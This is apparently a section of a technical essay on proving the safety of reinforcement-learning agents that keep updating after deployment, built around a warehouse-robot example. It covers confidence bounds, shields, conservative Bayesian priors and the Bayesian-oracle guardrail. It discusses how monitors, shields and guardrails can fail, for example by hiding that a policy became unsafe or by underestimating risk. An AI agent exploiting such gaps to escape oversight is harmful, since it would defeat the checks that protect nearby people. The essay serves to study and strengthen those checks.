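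Even a policy's own deliveries can mislead if someone chose the policy because of them. Suppose an engineer tries 20 policies for 100 deliveries each, keeps one that had no violations, and uses its record to bound its risk. Unknown to the engineer, all 20 have a risk of 3%. Each has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one has a clean record is

1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰ ≈ 62%.

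A hundred clean deliveries support a 95% upper bound of 2.95%, which is below the true risk. The engineer therefore gets a false bound 62% of the time, even though the policies were frozen and the deliveries independent. Each policy's bound, taken alone, is wrong less than 5% of the time. The engineer's error rate is higher because the engineer looks for a clean record, and every clean record from these policies gives a wrong bound.

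One remedy is for the engineer to use the 2,000 deliveries to choose a policy and then test only that policy on new ones. If it completes 149 clean deliveries, the 2% bound holds with 95% confidence. A policy with a risk of 3% would pass this test only 1.1% of the time.

The other remedy is to divide the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 policies, each bound may be wrong 0.25% of the time instead of 5%. A hundred clean deliveries then support a bound no lower than 5.8%, and a bound of 2% requires 297. That is about twice as many per policy as a single candidate would need, which seems a modest increase for comparing 20.

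Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, combines error sharing with importance weighting to evaluate all m candidate policies from one stream of recorded data. Each policy gets a confidence sequence for its average reward, with a permitted error of α/m. The method drops a policy when its upper limit falls below another policy's lower limit. The probability that it ever drops the best policy is at most α, however often the analyst checks. The amount of data needed to find the best policy grows only with the logarithm of m, but it roughly quadruples when the gap between the best two policies is halved.

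Molitor assumes overlap and policy values that do not change over time. The setting is also a bandit with one choice per person, so the weights do not multiply over a long episode. The list of candidates is fixed in advance, but a learning agent searches a continuous range of parameter values at each update for a policy that looks good on the recorded data. Judging the new policy by weighting the same data would repeat the engineer's mistake, this time with candidates that cannot be counted. Using data that played no part in the update avoids the problem.

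### Approving one update after another

Thomas and colleagues built this precaution into a learning algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user sets a minimum performance and a permitted error probability δ. The algorithm searches for a promising policy with one fifth of the recorded episodes and tests that single policy on the other four fifths, using importance weights. It returns the policy only if the lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

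The strictest version of the test relies on no false assumptions but is very conservative. In 100,000 simulated trials with a permitted error rate δ of 5%, its bound was never wrong. Thomas and colleagues also offer two tighter versions, one based on a t-test and one on resampling the data, which they call "semi-safe" because their error rate can exceed δ.

An agent that keeps learning has to pass such a test repeatedly. The paper originally stated that the chance of accepting a bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, or 2,000 deliveries for the warehouse robot, and no longer guarantees anything. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 updates would be at most 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Thomas notes that nobody had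 shown whether this tighter limit holds when the tests are linked by shared training data.

To keep the total below 5% forever, the operator can give each update a smaller share of that 5% than the one before. With the shares used earlier for betting accounts, update k gets 5%/(k(k + 1)). The table shows the effect for a robot with a clean record.

| Update | Permitted error | Clean deliveries needed for a 2% bound | Bound after 100 clean deliveries |
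|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 183 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 381 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 605 | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 833 | 15.5% |

The required number of deliveries grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of that error. But a robot that changes its policy every 100 deliveries has only 100 deliveries to test each policy, so the bound it can support gets worse with each update, even if the robot is becoming safer. The operator could make fewer updates and test each one for longer, or permit a 5% error at every update, which allows an average of one wrong approval per 20 tests and gives up any lifetime guarantee.

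### Updates that stay within the limit

Instead of testing a finished policy, the learning algorithm can restrict each update so that it is unlikely to exceed the limit. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, do this for a limit on expected safety cost. Let V be the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so the policy is within the limit if V ≤ 0. The method looks for a change ξ in the policy's parameters that is as close as possible to the direction that improves the reward fastest, subject to

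αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0.

Here ∇V · ξ is the predicted change in cost, and α and β are positive constants. If the policy's cost is well below the limit, V is negative and the update may use up some of the margin. At the limit the cost must not rise, and above the limit it must fall. The last term discourages large changes and leaves some room for errors in the estimates.

With one constraint and enough episodes, each update produces a policy within the limit with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. For H updates in a row, the probability that every resulting policy is within the limit is at least 1 − 2Hδ. With δ = 0.1% and a hundred updates, that probability is at least 80%.

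The theorem can require an enormous number of episodes if they come from old policies. It assumes that every action always has a probability above some value ν. With ν = 0.1 and 20 decisions per episode, the weights could be as large as 10²⁰, and the number of old episodes required grows with the square of that bound. Mestres and colleagues prove a tighter bound for policies whose parameters are close together. In a simulated navigation task, they used only episodes from the current policy and the one before it, and clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. The old episodes reduced the number of updates needed when the weights were clipped, but made little difference otherwise.

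But clipping biases the estimates, and the theorem assumes unbiased ones. The proof also treats the current policy as if it had been fixed before the old episodes took place, but some of those episodes were used to choose it, so the policy is again being judged partly on the data used to select it.

A later study, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), allows biased estimates and also covers limits on the probability of a violation. If the first policy is within the limit, then with a probability of at least 1 − Kδ, no policy in the next K updates exceeds it by more than a margin that depends on the bias and the sampling error. The method uses new episodes from each policy, which avoids the selection problem but takes a lot of data. To estimate the probability of a violation to within one percentage point with δ = 0.1%, the theorem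 requires about 160,000 episodes per update. Estimating the gradient of that probability takes many more if the policy has many parameters.

The researchers trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground in a squatting task, and its base and head below 0.2 metres in a crawling task. Policies trained on the same reward with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, violated these limits, while the new method's policies respected them. PPO with a penalty for violations did about as well on squatting, but only with the right penalty size, which varied from task to task. On the real drone, the new method's policy avoided approaching obstacles.

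These results are useful for training, but they are not evidence for the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet the theorem's requirements on the number of episodes and the size of the updates, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias. With a direct limit on the probability of a violation, learning tended to stall, possibly because violations were too sparse a signal, so they used a graded cost instead. Both robots received fully trained policies, so neither experiment tested learning after deployment.

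The error does not accumulate if one proof covers every policy the learner can reach. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts with a neural policy that is safe on its original task, and with labels for the unsafe actions in each state. It calculates a range for every parameter such that a policy with any combination of values within the ranges picks a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one. If a training step pushes a parameter out of its range, the method moves it back to the edge, so the guarantee holds after any number of updates.

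However, it covers only the original task and a robot that always takes its top-rated action, whereas a learner that explores also tries other actions. Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where labelling every unsafe action is easy. Labelling them all for a warehouse robot with cameras would be much harder.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

So far the monitor has only observed. Once it intervenes, it changes the data it collects. In the aisle example, the robot starts four cells from the closed area and has a 1.2% risk of entering it. Suppose the monitor stops the robot whenever it comes within one cell of the area, and a person leads it away. This happens in about 37 of 1,000 deliveries. The robot would have entered the closed area in about 12 of those and stayed out in the other 25, but nobody can tell which are which.

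The record now contains no violations, so by the rule of three, the risk for the robot together with its monitor is at most 0.3%. The policy's own risk is still 1.2%. An operator can rely on the 0.3% bound if they expect the monitor to stay in place and work, but needs the 1.2% figure if they are thinking of removing the monitor or worry that it will sometimes fail.

The monitor can estimate the policy's own risk by letting a random tenth of the robots continue and counting each resulting violation ten times. Over 1,000 deliveries, the estimate averages 1.2% with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.35 points if the monitor never intervened. This method also allows about one real entry into the closed area, which is unacceptable if people work there.

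An intervention also changes what the agent learns. If a shield replaces a turn into the aisle with a detour, the agent experiences the result of the detour and learns nothing about the turn. Unless the engineers add a penalty for blocked actions, the agent may keep choosing the turn indefinitely. Anisimov and colleagues warn that a shield can hide that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely. The operator can check for this by counting interventions. If the share of deliveries with an intervention rises from 1% to 10% after an update, the policy has probably become more dangerous, even if there are still no violations.

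Changing the shield also counts as changing the policy, because the robot and its shield choose actions together. A shielded robot's record therefore applies only to that robot with that shield.

### Shields that learn

A shield normally requires the environment's transition probabilities in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that estimates them while the agent learns. Its designer has to specify which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield allows an action if the estimated probability of staying safe for the next 100 steps is at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. It recalculates its estimates every 1,000 episodes.

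The researchers tested this in five simulated environments, repeating each configuration 100 times. In one environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it.

| Gravity environment | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 99.2% | 30.4 |
| Shield that learns | about 4% | 8.3 |
| Shield given the true probabilities | 4.5% | 19.9 |

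The learning shield made the final policy about as safe as the fully informed shield did, but the agent earned less than half as much reward. Much of the difficulty is that a cautious shield blocks actions it has too little data on as well as dangerous ones, so the agent can't collect the data needed to tell them apart.

The clearest case was a task in which an ant has to walk around a predator to reach a goal, and may slip towards the predator on the way. With one of the estimators, the ant almost never left the area around its starting point. This estimator, called MAP, gives a single figure for each probability and begins by treating all possible outcomes as equally likely. With the settings that Brorholt and colleagues used, if an action has two possible outcomes and one of them has not occurred in n tries, its estimated probability is

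9 / (18 + n).

This figure is 50% before any data, is still 32% after ten tries, and falls to 5% only after 162. An action that never causes a slip would therefore look dangerous for a long time, which probably helps explain why the ant stayed where it was. Two other estimators, which give intervals instead of single figures, let the ant reach the goal along narrow paths.

To collect the missing data, the agent has to try actions the shield would block, so at each step it has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted this exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had accepted a route. This kept it from finding better routes in the ant and gravity tasks.

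This exploration weakens the shield's protection during training. Over 100 steps, the agent makes five unshielded choices on average, and 99.4% of episodes include at least one. Not all of these choices are dangerous, but the shield no longer blocks the ones that are. For a warehouse where people work, engineers would have to collect these data in a simulator or an empty building.

A cautious shield does not always produce the safest policy either. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the shield's 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early on and used it often. The estimates for that route became precise, which made it look safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent on it.

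Updating the shield more often made the ant's final policy worse. When the shield changed every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the policy was unsafe in 9.7% of episodes instead of 4.5%, and its average reward fell from 5.3 to −10.7. Each new shield permits different actions, so the agent has to adapt to, in effect, a new environment.

Of the estimators, only PAC has a stated error probability after a finite number of episodes. Its intervals describe how the environment responds to each action, so they remain valid when the policy changes, as long as the environment stays the same and the designer has listed every possible transition. PAC divides a permitted error of 10% among the transitions, but not among successive updates of the shield, so the chance that some interval has been wrong can exceed 10% over many updates. PAC also needs the most data, and in some tasks its estimates never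 became precise enough for the shield to apply its normal 95% rule reliably.

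## What a record without accidents can prove

When an accident could kill someone, the limit must be far lower than 2%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the risk per episode is at most one in a million takes about three million episodes without an accident, all from one unchanged system. A warehouse robot that makes 200 deliveries a day would need about 41 years. A thousand identical robots would need 15 days if they all kept the same policy throughout.

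If the robot replaces its policy every 100 deliveries, three million deliveries involve 30,000 policies. A clean record would still show that their average risk per delivery was at most about one in a million, because a clean record is unlikely whenever the risks of the individual deliveries add up to three or more. But the newest policy would have made at most 100 of those deliveries, which is enough to show only that its risk per delivery is at most 2.95%.

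### The objection from aviation

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before agents kept learning after deployment. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system at that limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They add in a footnote that a system whose failure probability varies over time would need even more testing.

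They also examined reliability growth models, which predict the reliability of a program that engineers repair after each failure. Each repair creates a new program, much as an update creates a new policy, so the model extrapolates from the failure rates of earlier versions. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. By then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

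Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and pointed out that such strict targets can be reasonable, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. They also doubted the assumption that repairs only help. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

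In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the simulator limited the confidence those tests could give. The strongest reliability claim anyone can support depends on the system and on what other evidence exists. The researchers therefore rejected a common reading of their work, that no one can ever support a claim stronger than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

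### Two priors and one record

Engineers can use that other evidence through Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability distribution to the unknown risk. The prior distribution describes what the engineers believe before the system runs, and Bayes' rule combines it with the record to give a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the probability that this particular robot's risk is below the limit, which a confidence bound does not provide.

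Suppose two engineers agree that a robot's risk of a fatal accident per episode is either one in 10 million, if its design is sound, or one in 10,000, if it has a hidden flaw. One engineer puts the chance of a flaw at 1% and the other at 50%. The robot then completes 10,000 clean episodes. A flawed robot would do so with probability 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 36.8%, and a sound one with probability 99.9%. For the first engineer, the chance of a flaw falls to

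0.01 × 0.368 / (0.01 × 0.368 + 0.99 × 0.999) = 0.37%.

| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw before the record | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of a flaw after 10,000 clean episodes | 0.37% | 27% |
| Risk of an accident in the next episode | 0.5 in a million | 27 in a million |

The first engineer would accept the robot under a limit of one in a million, and the second would reject it. The rule of three, which uses no prior, gives an upper bound of 300 in a million.

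After 100,000 accident-free episodes, both engineers would put the risk at about 0.1 in a million. Their agreement is only limited reassurance, because neither allowed for a flaw with a risk of, say, one in 100,000. A robot with that flaw would produce the same record 37% of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini show that, under a standard prior meant to represent complete ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. Strong confidence that a system will run without failure for a long time therefore requires either a failure-free record at least as long or a strong prior belief, which needs its own justification.

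### The worst prior that fits

An engineer can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but may be able to defend one statement about it. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that agrees with that statement and uses the least favourable one.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this method to self-driving cars. Their statement is that, with probability θ, the risk is at most some engineering goal ε. The claim to be supported is that the risk is at most p, a less demanding limit. After n clean miles, the probability that the claim is true is at least

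θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This formula comes from a prior with only two possible risks. Cars that meet the goal have a risk of exactly ε, the highest the statement allows, so a clean record counts as little as possible in their favour. All other cars have a risk just above p, so they fail the claim but are as likely as possible to have a clean record.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is equally safe. Zhao and colleagues start from a prior degree of confidence that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. If that confidence is 90%, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough for a 95% probability that the car is at least as safe as a human, but if it is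 only 10%, 476 million are needed. No number of miles without a fatality can support a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the prior does not distinguish between risks below that level.

A single fatality greatly increases the mileage required. For a somewhat stricter limit of 0.41 per 100 million miles, a car with one fatality needs 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A uniform prior, under which all risks are equally likely, would require only 1.15 billion. After an accident, the worst prior becomes one in which cars that meet the goal are almost perfect, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is not one of them.

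Suppose the warehouse robot's operator is 90% confident that a new policy's risk is at most 0.1%. With this method, only 39 clean deliveries then give a 95% probability that the risk is within the 2% limit, compared with the 149 required by the exact formula behind the rule of three. A policy that lasts for 100 deliveries could pass such a test even if the operator's prior confidence were only 74%.

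The result depends mostly on the prior, however. A policy with a risk of 2.5% completes 39 clean deliveries 37% of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence on its own. If one update in ten produced such a policy, about 4% of the policies that passed would be over the limit, as promised. If half of the updates did, the figure would be about 28%.

### Doubt about the safety case

The same reasoning applies to a safety argument that might be mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an aircraft whose makers claim a risk of one in a billion per flight. Regulators are 99% sure of the claim and believe that the risk is at most one in a thousand if it is wrong. The risk of the next flight is then at most

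0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so proving an even lower risk under the original assumptions would make no practical difference.

Accident-free use reduces the doubt slowly. In another example, engineers are 80% confident that the risk of an accident is one in 100,000 per use. They need about 1,000 accident-free uses before the worst-case risk for the next use falls to one in 10,000. After n accident-free uses, the worst case is a flaw that causes an accident about once in n uses. A flaw that caused accidents much more often would probably have caused one already, and one that caused them much less often would add less risk.

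The least favourable prior depends on what the engineers want to calculate. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen to be cautious about one measure, such as the probability of meeting a limit, can be too optimistic about another, such as the expected risk.

### Starting small

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem: only large-scale deployment can provide enough data to show that a car is safe, but developers need confidence in its safety before they deploy it. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalise the usual response, which is to start with a small fleet and expand it as long as there are no accidents. They assess the probability of completing a limited period without an accident, which is easier than assessing the car's lifetime accident rate. Their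 "confidence horizon" is the amount of further operation for which the risk of an accident remains acceptable, and it grows with each accident-free period.

A similar calculation shows how fast operation could expand. Suppose the prior probability is 90% that a robot's risk is practically zero and 10% that the robot is flawed, in which case its risk could be anything. After 1,000 clean deliveries, the probability of a violation in the next 1,000 is at most 2.6%, compared with about 50% under the ignorance prior. For the next 3,000 deliveries, it is at most 4.9%. An operator who accepts a 5% risk per stage can therefore make each stage three times as long as the whole record before it. Starting from 1,000 clean deliveries, the robot would pass three million in the sixth stage. The total probability of a violation across all stages is at most 10%, because only a flawed robot can cause one.

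The horizon is measured in deliveries, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If each robot makes 200 deliveries a day, one robot takes 15 days to make 3,000 deliveries and ten robots take a day and a half. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast a fleet can grow without exceeding the accepted risk.

Their model requires every use to have the same probability of a mishap. They expect assessment to be easier for machines that do narrow tasks in protected places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, partly because there is less pressure to change them quickly. A warehouse robot that keeps learning loses that advantage, because its policy may last for only 100 deliveries when its confidence horizon is 3,000.

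### Carrying evidence through a change

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much a clean record for version A of a car says about version B. They add a second belief, that B is no worse than A, held with probability φ. If φ is 100%, the two records can be pooled. Anything less has a noticeable cost. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million clean miles that established its safety:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles B still needs |
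|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, version B needs more miles than version A did. The assessment of version A started from a 90% belief that it met the engineering goal, while that of version B starts only from the weaker belief that it is no worse than version A.

A longer clean record for A can even reduce confidence in B. Under the worst prior, B is worse than A only in cases where A was almost perfect. An extremely long clean record makes those cases more likely, and so makes it more likely that B is worse. Zhao and colleagues call this effect "too good to be true".

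The warehouse robot example uses the same 2% limit, the 0.1% goal and 90% confidence that the old policy met that goal. The old policy has made 100 deliveries without an accident. If the operator is at least 97.2% confident that the update made the policy no worse, the new policy has a 95% probability of being within the limit before it makes any deliveries. If the operator is only 90% confident, the new policy needs 57 accident-free deliveries to reach the same probability. The decision to let the robot continue therefore depends almost entirely on the operator's confidence in the update, which the monitor cannot observe.

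The risk that at least one update has made the policy worse also grows with the number of updates. If the updates are independent and each has a 99% chance of not making the policy worse, the chance that none of 100 updates made it worse is only about 37%.

### The 2026 framework

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) proposes a way to reuse part of an old record instead of accepting or discarding all of it. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven in winter and now has to drive in summer. Evidence is measured in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse. It also assumes 80% confidence, for each season, that the risk per scenario is at most 0.01%. The claim is that the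 risk in summer is at most 0.1%.

The reported probability that the claim is true is 84.4% with 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, and further winter evidence adds little. The researchers estimate that 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones.

These probabilities should be the lowest that any permitted prior gives, but they appear to be too high. One permitted prior puts 80% on a summer risk of 0.01% and 20% on a risk just above 0.1%. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, it gives

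0.8 × 0.980 / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 82.7%,

which is below the reported 84.4%. With the winter record included, a permitted prior gives 84.7% instead of 89.9%. In that prior, there is a 10% chance that the car is perfect in winter and just over the limit in summer. On these figures, the winter record adds about two percentage points, not five and a half. The idea of giving partial credit is still sound, but the credit is smaller than reported.

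The car's software stays the same throughout the example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so the framework does not yet cover an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

### Details missing from the record

A record can also mislead by leaving out details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a program that decides when a car should intervene to avoid danger. The program can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If there have been no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two types of failure.

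After one failure, the type of failure matters enormously. Suppose the log shows that the program missed a real danger. Without evidence to the contrary, the engineers can't rule out that good programs never fail in this way. If that is true, a single missed danger proves that the program is not a good one, and no later record can restore confidence. Even if the engineers can rule it out, the program may need about a thousand times as many clean decisions to recover as they would calculate if they ignored the type of failure. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

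What a clean record can show also depends on whether successive episodes are independent. For example, a robot may have a long clean record because the floor has been dry for months. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if engineers start with too little confidence in a system, clean tests eventually make them less confident that it is reliable. Salako and Muhammad obtain the same pattern in their example, where confidence rises at first but, with any doubt about independence, eventually falls to zero because a very long clean run starts to look like the product of unusually easy conditions. A record with a few isolated failures can sometimes be better evidence of reliability than a record with no failures.

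Salako and Muhammad state that their results apply only between significant software updates. A learning agent that updates every 100 deliveries would therefore need a new assessment after each update, or an argument that evidence about one policy applies to the next.

### What could show that an update is no worse

The argument for the car in summer relies on weather and traffic statistics, which describe only the environment. A policy update changes the driver, so it needs a different argument.

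Confidence might also come from the history of earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching the 97.2% confidence that the warehouse robot needed would therefore take 34 successful updates in a row. But the operator would have to know that each update was a success, which 100 deliveries per policy cannot show. The formula also assumes that all updates are alike. Littlewood and Strigini considered that optimistic even for ordinary software, and it is doubtful for a learner that has just discovered a new route.

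A simple safety device that does not learn is more promising. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's accident rate might stay roughly constant as its software evolves if a separate system prevents most accidents by bringing the car to a safe stop. The robot's equivalent would be a brake that engages at the edge of a closed area. But the brake's success depends on the situations the policy creates, such as approaching the edge at high speed, and an update can change those situations. Bishop and colleagues argued similarly in 2022 that engineers cannot measure a safety monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects.

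Methods from the previous section, such as importance weighting, a held-out test or a proof that covers every policy within a certain range, can also provide evidence about a new policy before it runs. Each method depends on assumptions, and the confidence φ can be no higher than the operator's confidence in those assumptions. It seems reasonable to use φ to combine this evidence with the robot's record, but not to replace the evidence.

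### The Bayesian oracle

A more ambitious proposal is to calculate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world that are all compatible with the data. One of them is correct, but nobody knows which. The highest risk that any of them predicts therefore cannot be lower than the true risk. To keep far-fetched theories from inflating this estimate, the calculation should exclude those that the data have made sufficiently implausible.

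Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. A guardrail blocks an action if the risk under some cautious but plausible theory exceeds a threshold.

For independent data from a fixed distribution, the guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of current weight and predicted risk. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the true risk never exceeds the risk that theory predicts. The proof relies on the true theory eventually outweighing all others. It does not establish how many observations are enough, and a learning agent's data are not independent.

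The result for dependent data is more relevant because each theory describes the whole sequence of observations, so it can include how the policy changes as the agent learns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. The data cannot be expected to favour other theories over the true one, so the inverse of the true theory's weight is a supermartingale. Multiplying that inverse by the prior weight gives a score that starts at 1, like a betting monitor's wealth, and the bound then follows from Ville's inequality.

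The guardrail then ranks the theories by weight. It lists each theory whose weight is at least a share α of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays there, the highest risk that any listed theory assigns to an action is an upper bound on that action's true risk. This holds for every action at every time, even if the policy keeps changing.

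This is consistent with the earlier proof that past data cannot bound the risk of an arbitrary new policy. Suppose the new policy's risk is 0.5% in world A, 60% in world B and 3% in world C, with prior weights of 98%, 1% and 1%. The history before the update is equally likely in all three worlds, so it leaves the weights unchanged, however long it is. With δ = 5%, α has to be just under 0.05%. World B therefore stays on the list, so the guardrail reports a risk of 60% for the first delivery after the update. Four accident-free deliveries would remove world B, and about 119 would remove world C.

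But under a 2% limit, the guardrail would block those deliveries. The operator would have to get the evidence elsewhere, for example from a simulator or an empty warehouse. If the true world had no prior weight, it would never be on the list, and the guarantee would not apply.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds. The agent knows the options' features but has to learn how they affect the reward. To represent a conflict between profit and safety, the system "explodes" and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a certain level. The researchers used 1,024 equally weighted theories and ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

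With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were few but reward was low. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all theories. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as restrictive as the one with a very low α.

The theorem covers only the restrictive end of this range. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α to be below 0.005%. When α is above about 0.1%, the theorem guarantees nothing. A high rate of correct bounds can also be misleading. In the experiment, the guardrail's estimate was above the true risk much of the time at large values of α, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk.

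The threshold also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Under some simple theories, a harmless action may count as dangerous, and no amount of data may rule those theories out, so the guardrail might block that action forever. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which would provide evidence that the guardrail might keep the agent from collecting. In practice, a neural network would also have to approximate the weights, since there are too many theories to list. The theorem does not cover errors in that approximation, and an agent that keeps learning might find actions whose risk the network underestimates.
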